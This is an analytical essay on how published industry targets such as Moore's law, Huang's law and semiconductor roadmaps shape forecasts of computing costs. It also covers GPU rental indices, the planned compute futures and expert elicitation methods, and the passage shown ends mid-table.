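Gordon Moore directed research at the chipmaker Fairchild Semiconductor and later cofounded Intel. In *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, Moore (1965) asked how many components a manufacturer should put on one chip to make each component as cheap as possible. Adding components spreads the cost of the silicon and packaging over more of them. But it also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip, so beyond some point the cost per component rises again. In 1965, the cost per component was lowest at about 50 components per chip. That number had roughly doubled every year, and Moore expected it to keep doubling for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 in 1975. He calculated that 65,000 components would fit in about a quarter of a square inch with the methods already in use.

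Moore's forecast came true, though it was based on little data. According to Mollick's (2006) history of Moore's law, the graph had only five points, and the last was a chip that Fairchild, where Moore worked, had not yet released. Moore was partly reporting what he could see in his own laboratory.

Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, split the growth in components per chip since 1959 into its sources. Chips had become about 20 times larger in area, and finer lines had let engineers pack components about 32 times more densely. Together these explain a 640-fold increase, but the number of components had grown about 65,000-fold. Moore attributed the remaining factor of about 100 to cleverness in circuit and device design, mainly wasting less of the chip's surface. He thought that cleverness could provide only another factor of four, because the newest memory designs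 already left little empty space. He therefore expected growth to slow to a doubling about every two years by the end of the decade. This was slightly cautious, since larger chips and finer lines alone had produced a doubling every 1.7 years.

Moore predicted the new rate correctly but not when it would begin. The memory chips he was counting on, charge-coupled devices, failed because natural background radiation disturbed them. Mollick notes that growth therefore slowed almost immediately instead of by 1980, and chips had fewer components than Moore had predicted.

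### From forecast to schedule

At first, hardly anyone treated these numbers as goals. Moore said of his 1975 forecast, "I don't think anybody was planning their business around it." The law became famous after 1977, when Robert Noyce, who founded Intel with Moore, reprinted Moore's graphs in *Science* and *Scientific American*. Moore had plotted only chips close to the limit of what factories could make, and had left out 1965 to 1968 because no product came close to that limit. Noyce presented the same curve as the complexity of chips in general, which made progress look smoother than it had been.

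People also kept changing what Moore's law meant. They applied it to components per chip, then to the density of memory chips, then to the speed of processors, with doubling times of one year, 18 months or two years. Mollick measured 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s and found that density doubled about every 26 months. He concludes that the law looks accurate partly because each version replaced one that no longer fitted. Its 60-year record as a forecast therefore combines several forecasts, some of which people chose after seeing the data.

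The later version of Moore's law lasted much longer than the earlier ones, and Mollick attributes much of this to foreign competition. By about 1980, chipmakers were using similar manufacturing methods and competing over DRAM memory. Buyers cared mainly about its price, and a new generation with four times the capacity appeared every two or three years. A company that fell behind this schedule would have had little to offer buyers.

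*Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), a history of Moore's law at Fairchild and Intel, explains that Intel could not keep up the law's pace alone because it relied on other companies for materials and manufacturing equipment. Moore and his associates therefore promoted the law throughout the industry and set up technology roadmaps, first for the United States and later for the world. The American trade association published editions of the U.S. roadmap in 1994 and 1997. For each coming generation of chips, a roadmap gives a year, a feature size, and the problems the industry has to solve by then.

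The two histories disagree about Moore's intentions. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* describes the law as a tool Moore designed to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Mollick thinks Moore revised it casually and attached little importance to it. Both could be right about different periods, because Moore's remark about business plans concerns 1975 and the roadmaps came almost two decades later.

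### Why companies would keep to a shared date

A new generation of chips needs new machines, a new factory and new designs, and none of these is worth much without the others. The toolmaker has to start first, years before it can sell a machine. The chipmaker has to commit to a factory before the machines are finished, and designers begin work on chips that no factory can yet make. If any of them is late, the others have spent their money too early.

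A toolmaker in this position should invest if

s × p² × R > C

where C is the cost of developing the machine, R is the revenue if everything works, s is the chance that the technology works, and p is the chance that the chipmakers will be ready on time. The designers have the same chance of being ready, independently, which is why p is squared.

Suppose development costs $1 billion, success would bring in $3 billion, and the technology has a 90% chance of working. If the toolmaker thinks each of the other two groups, chipmakers and designers, is 50% likely to be ready, its expected revenue is about $0.7 billion and it should not invest. If a roadmap that everyone has signed raises each of those probabilities to 80%, its expected revenue is $1.7 billion and it should invest. Chipmakers and designers can reason in the same way, so a published date can change what happens even if the technology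 stays the same.

The same formula shows when a target date makes no difference. If the technology has only a 30% chance of working, the toolmaker should expect $0.9 billion even if it is certain of its partners, so a roadmap won't change its decision. If success would bring in $6 billion instead of $3 billion, a 90% chance of working and 50% confidence in the others are enough without a roadmap. Targets matter most between these cases, when progress is possible and profitable but only if the companies act together.

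In *Knowing Machines*, the sociologist MacKenzie argues that steady technical trends persist partly because engineers believe they will. His main evidence comes from supercomputers. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the field broadly agreed that speeds would rise about tenfold every five years, and designers used that figure to judge how fast their next machine had to be. The designer of the ETA10 supercomputer told MacKenzie he had decided that it must be ten times as fast as its predecessor. A chip expert expected the chips to be about four times as fast, so the designer used enough processors in parallel to supply the remaining factor of 2.5.

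The expected rate also discouraged designers from aiming higher. A faster design would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and MacKenzie argues that managers and financiers would have stopped it. If this is right, a shared number makes both slower and faster progress less likely, and forecasters have a good reason to cluster around it. But MacKenzie had not been able to interview Seymour Cray, the best-known designer in the field, or any Japanese designers. He also notes that almost nobody had published research on what determined the pace of Moore's law, so applying his argument to chips was still a conjecture.

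*Promising technology* (Van Lente, 1993) describes a related process in which promises become requirements. An engineer promises that chips will be twice as dense in two years, a company puts the promise in its plan, and soon a team that aims lower has to explain why. Van Lente illustrated the broader influence of technological promises with the international race to build high-definition television.

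People in the industry often describe Moore's law as a self-fulfilling prophecy. *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law*, an engineer's essay in IEEE Spectrum, argues that it became one and that nothing about it was inevitable. Moore came to a similar view. In *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future*, van Gerven quotes him as saying that the law had become something that "almost drove the semiconductor industry". These accounts are some evidence, but not strong evidence, because people can misjudge what influences them. The estate agents in the anchoring experiment seldom mentioned the list price that had influenced them, and engineers could as easily overrate the influence of a famous law.

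### Did the target set the pace?

Chipmakers would have had good reason to shrink transistors even without Moore's law. The Shape of Code's *Moore's law was a socially constructed project* (2022) explains that if smaller transistors let a manufacturer fit twice as many chips on a silicon wafer, and the wafer costs much less than twice as much to process, each chip becomes cheaper. If the wafer costs 30% more to process, for example, the cost per chip falls by 35%.

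This incentive explains the shrinking of transistors better than the growing number on each chip. According to The Shape of Code, chips would have stalled at about 150,000 transistors in the early 1980s without software that automates chip design, because companies could not have hired enough engineers to draw larger circuits by hand. Transistors would have kept shrinking, but Moore's law, which concerns the number on each chip, would have stopped.

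Chips improved faster before the industry had a target, which fits poorly with the idea that its targets make themselves come true. Components per chip doubled every year until 1975, and Moore recalled that nobody was planning around his forecast in those years. His figures, adjusted for growth in chip area, show density doubling about every 16 months from 1959 to 1975. The density of the memory chips in Mollick's data doubled every 26 months, in a period when the industry did take Moore's law seriously. Easy improvements were running out, as Moore had predicted, so the roadmaps may still have prevented a worse slowdown. They may also have made progress steadier without making it faster, which would justify a narrower forecast range.

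The late 1990s are a better test because the industry had published dates by then. The 1994 roadmap scheduled chips with 0.18-micrometre features for 2001 and 0.13-micrometre features for 2004, but companies were selling them by 1999 and 2001 respectively. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that the performance of Intel's desktop processors was growing slightly faster than 69% a year in those years. They find a rate of 69% a year for the 16-bit performance of NVIDIA's best data-centre chips.

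This counts against the idea that a shared date makes companies less ambitious. Defenders of the self-fulfilling account can reply that each company expected its rivals to meet the roadmap's date and tried to get there first. That may well be what happened. But the account then fits both companies that meet a date and companies that beat it by three years, so it is of little use for forecasting which will happen.

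The slowdown in processor speeds that followed is harder to explain by expectations, because nobody in the industry had aimed for it. In 1965 Moore had pointed out that smaller circuits could run faster without producing more heat per unit of area. Chipmakers relied on this for decades, until very small transistors began to leak too much current in the mid-2000s. Epoch AI notes that the clock speeds of processors, meaning the number of steps they perform each second, have risen only marginally for many years. Chipmakers instead added more processing units to each chip, so transistor counts kept rising.

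Intel is a second case. It helped create the roadmaps and, according to *Driving Semiconductor Innovation*, dominated the industry until the mid-2010s. It was probably as committed to the schedule as any company. Yet Intel planned to start making its 10-nanometre chips around 2016 and did not sell them in large numbers until 2019. By then the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC was making chips of similar density. Believing in the schedule was not enough for Intel to meet it, and the industry's progress did not depend on Intel doing so.

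IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* takes a middle position and compares the law to economic regularities, which depend partly on physical scarcity and partly on what institutions such as central banks announce. MacKenzie also accepts that many confident technological predictions fail and that the material world limits which trends can last. The evidence fits this view better than either extreme. A shared schedule probably helped companies invest at the same time, while physics and demand determined which schedules they could keep.

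### Density is not price

Even when companies meet a density target exactly, the target is a poor guide to what a buyer will pay. In his first paper, Moore expected the chip with the lowest cost per component to have about 1,000 components in 1970, 20 times as many as in 1965, with each component costing a tenth as much. The number of components would rise faster than the cost of each one fell, so the whole chip would cost twice as much to make.

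Moore was also writing about manufacturing cost, to which the seller adds a margin. MacKenzie reports that for many years the basic rule among makers of high-performance American computers was to charge three times the manufacturing cost. While a rule like that holds, prices follow costs. But buyers could not tell from a roadmap of feature sizes that the margin was about to change.

Del Sozzo and colleagues point out that when Moore's law was at its height in the 1990s, processors improved without the large increases in price and energy use that have come with better NVIDIA GPUs. The GPUs' price-performance improved despite their rising prices, but this improvement depended on design changes such as Tensor Cores as well as on transistor density.

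Memory is the clearest warning against using the industry's targets to forecast prices. For decades the industry used DRAM to measure its progress and planned new generations years ahead. Even so, memory capacity per dollar on NVIDIA's data-centre chips has grown slowly, and DRAM prices had jumped by March 2026. A forecaster who had relied on density targets would have missed both. The targets are even less directly tied to GPU-hour prices, which also depend on how many chips are available to rent.

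### A thousandfold gain in eight years

NVIDIA's best-known number is Huang's law, named after its chief executive, Jensen Huang. It has no official wording. Epoch AI uses an early version, a 25-fold improvement every five years, which is 90% a year. At a trade show in 2024, NVIDIA reported a 1,000-fold gain in AI computing over eight years, or about 138% a year. NVIDIA's figure has risen mostly because what it measures has changed, whereas Moore revised his law downwards as easy improvements ran out.

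Del Sozzo and colleagues give the two ends of the 2024 comparison. The P100, from 2016, performs 19 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The B200, from 2024, performs 20,000 trillion on 4-bit numbers with sparsity, which doubles the advertised speed. Going from 16 bits to 4 halves the bit width twice, and each halving usually doubles the speed again. The headline can therefore be written as

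1,053 = 2 (sparsity) × 4 (precision) × 132 (everything else)

The table removes these factors in turn. The last row uses an assumed price increase of about 23% a year, the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found for NVIDIA's best chip of each year. At that rate, the price rises by a factor of about 5.1 over eight years.

| B200 compared with P100 | Multiple over eight years | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|
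| 4 bits with sparsity against 16 bits | 1,053 | 139% |
| 4 bits without sparsity against 16 bits | 526 | 119% |
| 16 bits without sparsity on both chips | 132 | 84% |
| The same, per dollar of purchase price | 26 | 50% |

The last figure is almost the same as the 49% a year that Epoch AI measured for recent purchases. The match is partly luck, because the price is estimated from a trend rather than taken from a quoted price. Even so, a 1,000-fold claim and a 26-fold gain for buyers can both describe the same two chips.

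Part of the 132-fold gain comes from system size. The B200 joins two large pieces of silicon in one package, and the P100 has one, so the gain per piece of silicon is only 66-fold. Buyers may not care, since they pay for the package, but a factor of two came from putting more silicon in it. The effect can be much larger for whole systems. A company that compared a rack of 72 chips with an older server of eight would add a factor of nine from the number of chips alone.

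The gain also depends on the workload. Users limited by memory benefit mainly from higher bandwidth, which on NVIDIA's best chips has grown by about 30% a year, or eightfold in eight years. A 4-bit number also takes up a quarter of the space of a 16-bit one, so a user who can accept the lower precision might see a 32-fold gain, which is still far from 1,000-fold.

Someone whose model runs well at 4 bits, has zeros in the right pattern and is rarely slowed by memory could still get most of the advertised gain, because the P100 has no faster mode for 4-bit numbers. The headline is therefore not false, but it would be a mistake to extend it. To repeat the same gains from precision over the next eight years, chipmakers would have to go from 4 bits to 1, and they would also need a second doubling from sparsity. Del Sozzo and colleagues also note that the 2024 version uses only five chips or chip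 families. Their own fastest trend, for 16-bit performance with sparsity, is 73% a year.

### When a maker's number reaches independent forecasters

Huang's law, under which GPUs become 25 times faster in five years, was already in circulation when Epoch AI studied GPU prices in 2022. The researchers plotted it beside their own data, in which GPU speed had doubled every 2.31 years, or grown by a factor of 4.5 in five years. Epoch AI called the law "strongly overstated" as a description of the whole trend.

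The researchers therefore saw an ambitious number and did not follow it, as forecasters with good data can do. But they may have discounted it slightly too much. Their main trend used 32-bit speeds, while the law concerns AI computing, and they warned that the two were not quite comparable. At 16 bits, the improvement from the P100 to the B200 works out to 84% a year, close to the 90% in the law's early version. That comparison makes NVIDIA's progress look faster because the P100 came out just before the first Tensor Cores, but it suggests that much of the disagreement in 2022 was about what to measure.

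In 2022 Intel projected, from internal analysis, that chips would reach 1e15 FLOP/s around 2030. Epoch AI cited this projection as background in its model of physical limits, which put the ceiling for GPUs between 1e14 and 1e15 FLOP/s. Intel's projection is at the top of that range.

The model's agreement with the projection may not be independent support, even though the projection was not an input. The researchers had to choose some inputs by judgement, including the minimum number of transistors a processing core needs. The lowest figure in their data was 600,000, and the lowest for GPUs used in machine learning was 2.4 million. They picked a range they thought plausible. People who know a prominent estimate could, without noticing, favour inputs that lead to it. There is no evidence in the model that this happened. Researchers can rule it out by committing to such inputs before they read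 anyone else's forecast.

The other reason is that the two figures may not measure the same thing. Epoch AI's ceiling is for 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores, but Epoch AI reports Intel's projection without a precision. If Intel meant 16-bit arithmetic, the H100 had practically reached the projected speed in the year Intel published it, but it was still about 15 times too slow if Intel meant ordinary 32-bit arithmetic. Depending on the precision, a forecaster could call the projection eight years too pessimistic or quite ambitious. The projection also doesn't include a price.

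The industry's roadmaps now also include an end date. According to Epoch AI, the 2022 edition of the international roadmap projects that the shrinking of chip features will level off around 2028, about two years before the middle estimate in Epoch AI's own model. Publishing such a date could also help make it come true. A toolmaker that expects its customers to stop shrinking their chips has little reason to develop the next machine, even if the physics would allow one more generation. Shrinking would then stop on schedule, and forecasters might take that as proof of a physical limit.

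## Can market prices for computing replace expert forecasts?

Market prices can't yet replace expert forecasts of computing costs, because the markets are only starting and will cover at most the next three years. One advantage they have over roadmaps and company targets is that people who trade on a bad forecast lose money. All the contracts so far are based on GPU-hour prices, so forecasting purchase prices would still require other methods even if the markets were very good.

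### How an index turns many rents into one price

Anyone who wants to trade future rents first has to agree on what the rent is. CF Benchmarks' *CF H100 Neo-Cloud GPU Compute Index* (2026) is a draft method, not yet approved by the company's oversight body, that sets out the whole calculation. It covers on-demand rental of one H100 from 15 providers and leaves out "hyperscalers", the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon and Microsoft. The index publisher repeats these steps every hour:

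1. Collect advertised prices, convert them to dollars per GPU-hour, and drop duplicates and prices more than 24 hours old.
2. Average each provider's prices. Exclude a provider if its average has changed by more than 33% since its last accepted value, or if it is more than 60% away from the median provider.
3. If fewer than five providers remain, publish the previous value again.
4. Otherwise, average all the remaining prices with equal weight, but limit each provider to 25% of the total.

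The 33% rule catches typing errors, but it would also exclude a provider that actually raised its price by 40%, until its average came within 30% of the median. The index would therefore lag at the start of a sudden shortage.

A provider's weight can still exceed the 25% limit, because the formula applies the limit only once. Suppose five providers list 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 prices. The formula cuts the largest provider's weight from 60% to 25% and divides the other 35 percentage points among the remaining four in proportion to the number of prices each lists. This raises the second provider's weight from 20% to 37.5%.

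Ornn's index includes only completed rentals. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* combines online prices with a survey of contracts for the H100, and phases in each new survey result so that the index doesn't jump. This smoothing makes the index vary less than the market does, so a forecaster who estimated volatility from it would probably set too narrow a range. That is a reason to prefer an unsmoothed index like the one CF Benchmarks proposes.

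These choices help explain why one measure of the H100's rent was 29% higher than another in mid-October 2026. The index of completed rentals, at $2.74, gives more weight to larger deals, according to EconoTimes, and large customers can usually negotiate discounts. The median advertised rate, at $3.53, came from 34 providers and counted small and large providers equally. Timing explains little of the gap, since the rental index had fallen only 1.8% in the previous week.

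The choice of providers can matter even more. *AquiLLM* (2026), a paper on AI tools for scientists, reports September 2026 H100 prices of about $2 to $3.50 an hour at specialist clouds and $7 to $11 at hyperscalers. The October median was slightly above the specialist range, either because the sample included some expensive providers or because list prices had risen since September, as they had at Nebius.

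### Futures that have not started trading

A futures contract fixes a price today for a later date. CME Group, a large American exchange company, announced in May 2026 that it would offer futures on rents for the H100 and B200, using indices from the data company Silicon Data. According to CME Group's *The new currency for the AI economy*, each contract covers 730 GPU-hours, or one chip for about a month, and traders will be able to buy contracts up to 36 months ahead. At $2.74 an hour, a contract would be worth about $2,000. The two sides settle the difference in cash, without delivering any computing, based on Silicon Data's index of on-demand rents at neoclouds.

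Dina (2026), in *Nvidia GPU rentals become a tradable commodity on 5 October*, explains that data-centre operators could sell these futures to lock in their income, and AI developers could buy them to limit their costs. For example, an operator who sells one contract at $2.20 an hour receives $292 if the index ends at $1.80, which makes up for lower rents. If the index ends at $3.00, the operator pays $584 but earns more from customers. Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* points out that this protection fails if the operator's own rents don't follow the index.

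CME did not launch its computing futures on 5 October as planned. In August the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the American futures regulator, asked for public comments on computing contracts by 20 October. The consultation did not in itself postpone the launch, but Campbell reported in *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* that CME would not have approval in time. On 29 October, Srinivasan (2026) reported in *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* that the regulator had received more than 100 responses and that exchanges were still preparing to launch. In mid-November, CME still said on its website that the contracts would launch "later this year", pending regulatory review.

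Rival plans are no further along. Intercontinental Exchange (ICE), which owns the New York Stock Exchange, announced cash-settled futures on Ornn's index in May 2026. The futures may cover the H100, H200, B200 and the RTX 5090 gaming card. ICE also needs approval and gave no launch date. *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* (2026) describes a third plan, which Nodal Exchange and the index provider Compute Desk announced in September.

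The regulator's doubts also give forecasters reason to be careful with these prices. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (2026), the CFTC takes the preliminary view that private deals with undisclosed prices carry most of the market's value, that a few dominant companies may have a lot of pricing power, and that one provider's GPU-hour may not be interchangeable with another's. The CFTC also asks whether it should allow a contract that depends on data it can't check.

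### Forward curves and prediction markets

Forward prices for computing already exist without futures. Silicon Data launched its GPU Forward Curve in April 2026, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). A forward curve is a series of prices for successive future dates. 杨 reports in *CME将于10月5日推出GPU算力期货，追踪H100与B200租赁成本* that this one covers the H100, B200 and A100 up to 36 months ahead. Silicon Data overstates what the curve shows by presenting it as the market's collective expectation.

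Before futures trade, analysts can build a forward price curve by comparing rental contracts of different lengths. Suppose a provider charges $2.40 an hour for a one-year contract and $2.20 for a two-year contract. Ignoring interest, the second year costs 2 × 2.20 − 2.40 = $2.00 an hour. The provider may expect rents to fall to $2.00, or it may expect no fall and offer a discount because the customer guarantees two years of income. Both explanations fit the same contract prices, so the $2.00 figure may not be the provider's forecast.

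The prediction market Kalshi already lets people bet on computing prices. Bautzer (2026) reported in *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures* that CME's chief executive, Terry Duffy, complained about this while waiting for the regulator. A typical prediction-market contract pays $1 if an event happens, so its price is roughly the probability that traders give the event. Suppose contracts on whether the H100's rent will be above $2.50, $3.00 and $3.50 on some date cost 70, 40 and 15 cents. These prices imply a median of about $2.83 and a 15% chance of a rent above $3.50, whereas a single futures price would not show the range of rents traders expect.

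Options on futures could also show how uncertain traders are. *The Graded Kilobyte* (2026), a proposal for a market in AI inference, argues that option prices would continuously measure how fast the cost of AI could change, based on bets traders make with real money. Perpetual futures, which the CFTC also asks about, would be less useful to a forecaster. They never expire, so their price follows the current rent and isn't tied to any future date.

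Kalshi's prices may also represent the wrong buyers for forecasting training costs. Augment, a trading platform, argues that the prices mainly reflect start-ups that rent by the hour and neoclouds that finance the hardware. The leading AI companies, which carry out the largest training runs, secure their supply years ahead, so hourly rents affect them much less.

### Why storage matters

Gold futures prices contain little information about the future price of gold, because gold is easy to store. If an ounce costs $1,000 today, and borrowing and storage together cost 5% a year, a one-year futures price has to stay near $1,050. If it were much higher, traders could buy gold, store it and sell futures for a nearly certain profit. The futures price therefore mostly reflects today's price plus borrowing and storage costs, regardless of where people expect the gold price to go.

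Nobody can do this with computing, because an hour in which a GPU sits idle is lost. Electricity has the same problem, and the CFTC mentions it as a precedent. Without storage to tie the forward price to today's price,

forward price = expected future price + risk premium

The premium is what one side pays the other to take on risk. It is positive if buyers want to avoid high prices more than sellers want to avoid low ones, and negative if the reverse is true. Computing futures could be more informative than gold futures because their price can fall well below today's rental price if traders expect computing to get cheaper, but a forecaster still has to separate that expectation from the premium.

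Suppose the H100 rents for $2.74 now and a contract for a year from now trades at $2.20. The table shows the rent traders expect under three assumptions about the premium, which is expressed as a percentage of that expected rent.

| Risk premium | Expected rent in a year | Expected change from $2.74 |
|---|---|---|
| −10% | $2.44 | −11% |
| 0 | $2.20 | −20% |
| +10% | $2.00 | −27% |

The same market price is consistent with a small fall or one more than twice as large, depending on the risk premium. The premium can also differ by delivery date. *A pricing measure to explain the risk premium in power markets* (2013) develops a model that can reproduce a pattern found in electricity markets, in which the premium is positive for delivery soon and negative for delivery much later.

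Computing could follow a similar pattern. Neoclouds that borrow to buy chips have good reason to lock in their income for years, while the largest buyers already have long supply contracts and less need for protection. Distant futures would then trade below the rent people expect, and a forecaster who ignored the premium would predict too large a fall in rent. This is only a guess, because estimating a premium requires many settled contracts, and CME and ICE have none.

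Expected prices also differ from the medians that experts usually give. If uncertainty about next year's rent follows a bell curve on a log scale with a standard deviation of 0.40, the expected rent is about 8% above the median, because a shortage can raise rents by more dollars than a glut can lower them.

Buying a chip is a partial substitute for storing computing time, since the owner gets all the chip's future hours. If forward rents were far above the cost of owning and running a chip, companies could buy chips and sell the future hours at a profit. That should eventually bring forward rents down, but only as fast as manufacturers can deliver chips and builders can finish data centres. In 2026, rents stayed well above the cost of the chips for months.

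### Three years of an old chip

Long-run forecasts estimate how much computing a dollar will buy on the best hardware available in five, ten or thirty years, but the planned CME contracts cover only two named chips for three years. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) notes that new GPU generations arrive every 18 to 24 months, so a chip may be outdated by the end of even a one-year contract. It also argues that NVIDIA's pricing decisions largely determine GPU prices. If so, forecasting those prices would partly mean forecasting NVIDIA's strategy.

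The price of an old chip contains some information about newer ones, because users can choose between them. Suppose new chips improve price-performance by 49% a year, rents per operation fall to match, and chips stay as scarce as they are now. The H100's rent would then have to fall by a third each year to stay competitive, from $2.74 to about $0.83 after three years. If the forward price for three years out were $1.50 instead, that would suggest that traders expected slower progress, a worse shortage or both, although a risk premium could also explain part of the difference. We couldn't tell from the price alone how much each factor contributed.

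A contract for a fixed amount of computation would be closer to what long-run forecasters need. The Chinese company DataCanvas already bills customers by a unit that *From Nominal Capacity to Deliverable Compute* defines as 312 trillion 16-bit FLOP/s for one hour. An H100 provides about 3.2 of these units an hour, so renting one at $2.74 an hour works out to $0.86 per unit. Futures on such a unit could continue from one chip generation to the next. They would still depend on the choice of numerical precision, and users whose workloads are limited by memory would get less computation than the unit's nominal amount.

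Traders can also share a mistaken belief. In theCUBE's *Carmen Li, Silicon Data & Compute Exchange*, Li, who runs Silicon Data, recalls people asking in 2025 why anyone needed price indices when computing would keep getting cheaper forever. On-demand rents at neoclouds then rose 15% to 20% in early 2026. If futures had existed in 2025, their prices would probably have reflected the belief that computing would keep getting cheaper. Traders would have learned from their losses afterwards, but a forecaster who relied on the 2025 price would have made the same mistake.

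### When the benchmark is also an anchor

A widely read index could change the rents it measures. The CFTC asks whether a listed contract would affect the rates that providers post and how they price private deals. If providers check the index before setting their own prices, their rents will move closer together. Some of that would be healthy, because customers could see when they were overpaying. But if the index uses advertised rates, and providers base those rates on the index, the index will partly measure its own effect on prices.

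Whether this happens is unknown. The electricity research above studied risk premiums, not whether a benchmark anchors people's estimates. The closest evidence is the experiment with a shared probability, in which the existing value influenced forecasters' edits without making them less accurate. A computing index based on many real deals could be just as harmless, because it would reflect what many people know. An index based on a few posted rates would be more likely to spread an error.

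Futures also give people a reason to distort the index. In the five-provider example, the provider with 37.5% of the weight could raise its posted prices by 13%, well within the 33% limit, and move the index up from $2.74 by about 5%, or $0.14. If it held 1,000 futures contracts that settled on that index, it would gain about $100,000 and lose only the customers who left while its prices were higher. An index of completed rentals is harder to move this way because somebody has to pay the inflated price, but a trader with enough contracts could still profit from doing so.

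*The Graded Kilobyte* acknowledges this danger but argues that speculators would also watch the index for errors, because they lose money when it is wrong. That is plausible in a busy market with public data, but less so when most deals are private, because speculators then have little to check the index against.

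## How should a forecaster use a published target?

A forecaster should make an estimate before looking at the target, then move the estimate part of the way towards the target. The size of the move should depend on how accurate similar targets have been. Expert elicitation procedures suit the first step, and the second is a short calculation.

*Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) describes SHELF, a procedure in which a facilitator takes about four to eight experts through a series of judgements. One person can follow most of the steps alone. *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA (Investigate Discuss Estimate Aggregate)* (Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues, 2026) gives instructions for a similar procedure that can also be run over email. It is written for doctors planning trials of treatments for rare diseases. Neither procedure deals specifically with published targets, so forecasters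 have to adapt them.

### Before anyone sees the target

In SHELF, all the experts must agree on a precise definition of the quantity, because otherwise they may answer different questions without noticing. For chips, the definition needs a numerical precision, a date, an inflation adjustment and a choice between the purchase price and the GPU-hour price. Jiang and colleagues recommend that two independent specialists check the questions for ambiguity. If the group settles the definition only after reading the target, it may forecast whatever the company chose to advertise, such as a 1,000-fold gain that comes to about 26-fold per dollar.

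The facilitator then circulates a dossier of evidence and asks the experts to add anything missing. O'Hagan recommends this because people otherwise rely on what comes to mind easily, which is often recent work or their own. Checking the date of every figure in the dossier might also have caught the outdated price table in the 2022 forecasting tournament. Under SHELF, a company's target would normally go into the dossier with the other evidence. Holding it back until after the first estimates makes those estimates slightly less informed, but lets the group see how the target changes them.

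The dossier should cover policy, economic and social factors as well as engineering. In a pilot study of technology forecasting, forecasters briefed on these factors gave wider ranges than those who received no help. Experts' ranges are usually too narrow, so the extra width was probably an improvement, but only a comparison with outcomes could show that the ranges were better calibrated. The researchers propose going back and forth between technical experts and people who understand policy and how technologies spread. For chips, a briefing might cover export controls, electricity supply and NVIDIA's profit margin.

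After a practice question, such as tomorrow's temperature at noon, each expert privately writes down a lowest and a highest plausible value. The facilitator asks them to imagine hearing that the true value was just outside this range. If they would believe the report, the range is too narrow. They give a median only after this check. O'Hagan argues that the two extremes act as anchors on opposite sides of the median, so their effects roughly cancel out. This is plausible, but asking for the extremes first isn't enough to prevent overconfidence. At least one of the online energy surveys used this order, and those surveys still gave narrower ranges than interviews.

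The experts finish with quartiles, the values that split their probability into four equal parts. SHELF uses these instead of a 95% range because people seem to read "95%" as "very likely". O'Hagan asked people on a training course how long to allow for a drive to Heathrow Airport that normally takes 33 minutes. Some first gave a time they were 95% confident would be enough, and others first gave a time they were almost sure would be enough. Each group's answers averaged about 90 minutes, but the sample was small.

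If an expert's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a log scale, the quartiles give its standard deviation:

standard deviation = ln(upper quartile / lower quartile) / 1.35

The five-year random-walk forecast has a central gain of 7.4 times and a standard deviation of 0.55 in natural log units, which puts its quartiles at about 5.1 and 10.7 times.

Even the answer form can influence a forecast. In *Forecasting the Results of Experiments*, people predicted the results of three economics experiments. The researchers randomly varied the reference values people saw and how they entered their answers. Most of these changes made little difference, but people gave higher forecasts when the on-screen slider covered a wider range. An empty text box avoids this problem.

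Asking "how likely is it that the company will meet its target?" at this stage would reveal the target. Some of the energy surveys that Nemet and colleagues studied used similar questions about the probability of reaching particular goals, and converted the answers into percentiles. An experiment by O'Hagan shows the risk. About 180 people estimated the probability that England and Wales had more than 8 million Muslims in 2011, and the probability that it had more than 2 million. On average, those who saw the 8 million question first gave higher probabilities on both questions. The pattern appeared in all ten courses where he tried this, with one small exception.

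### Showing the target

Once the first estimates are recorded, the facilitator reveals the target, who issued it and why, which price it refers to, and what it assumes. The American fuel-cell target, for example, assumes high production volume.

The experts also need to know how far similar targets have missed, but the format of this information can affect how much weight they give the target. Gaertig and Simmons (2023) showed people an adviser's best guess about quantities such as future deaths from COVID-19, and let them choose between that and their own forecast. In all but one study, people tended to choose the adviser's forecast more often when it came with a confidence interval. The width of the interval and the quality of the advice made no difference. A facilitator who shows several targets should therefore present them in the same format, because a target with an error range may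 get extra weight just for having one.

The experts should give their second estimates straight after seeing the target, before they discuss it, because discussion also changes estimates. In *Group elicitations yield more consistent, yet more uncertain experts in understanding risks*, 14 experts on New Zealand's coastal bays gave ranges in interviews and again after a group workshop. Their ranges were wider on average after the workshop in all four subject areas. Similar widening could hide any narrowing caused by the target.

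After the discussion, the experts can revise once more. SHELF ends with the group agreeing on one set of probabilities, whereas in IDEA each expert gives a final estimate and an analyst combines them. The IDEA version is better for this purpose because it shows how far each person moved. It also avoids a danger O'Hagan describes, that seeking agreement can make a group overconfident.

The written record should include both estimates, the reasons for any change, and how far each expert moved towards the target:

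share of the way moved = ln(second estimate / first estimate) / ln(target / first estimate)

An expert who raises a forecast from 7 times to 9 times after seeing a target of 30 times has moved 17% of the way to the target on a log scale. The published forecast should also show the target separately, so that readers can see the gap. *Forecasting the Electric Transformation in Transportation* (2017) projects the performance of electric car batteries from past data and compares the result with the US Department of Energy's goals. The comparison shows that progress would be too slow to meet the goals for driving range.

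### How much weight the target deserves

In an invented example, the trend implies a gain of 7.4 times over five years, with a standard deviation of 0.55 on the log scale, and a chipmaker announces a target of 30 times. The company's past targets were typically double the gains it achieved, and even after a correction for that, their errors had a standard deviation of 1.0.

The forecaster first halves the target to 15, then weights the two numbers by their precision, which is one divided by the variance:

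weight on target = 0.55² / (0.55² + 1.0²) = 0.23

ln(combined gain) = 0.77 × ln 7.4 + 0.23 × ln 15 = 2.16

combined standard deviation = √(1 / (1/0.55² + 1/1.0²)) = 0.48

The combined forecast is a gain of about 8.7 times. With the same multiplier as before, the 90% range changes from 2.7–20 times to 3.6–21 times. The table compares this method with other ways of handling the target.

| Treatment of the target | Central forecast |
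|---|---|
| Ignore it | 7.4 times |
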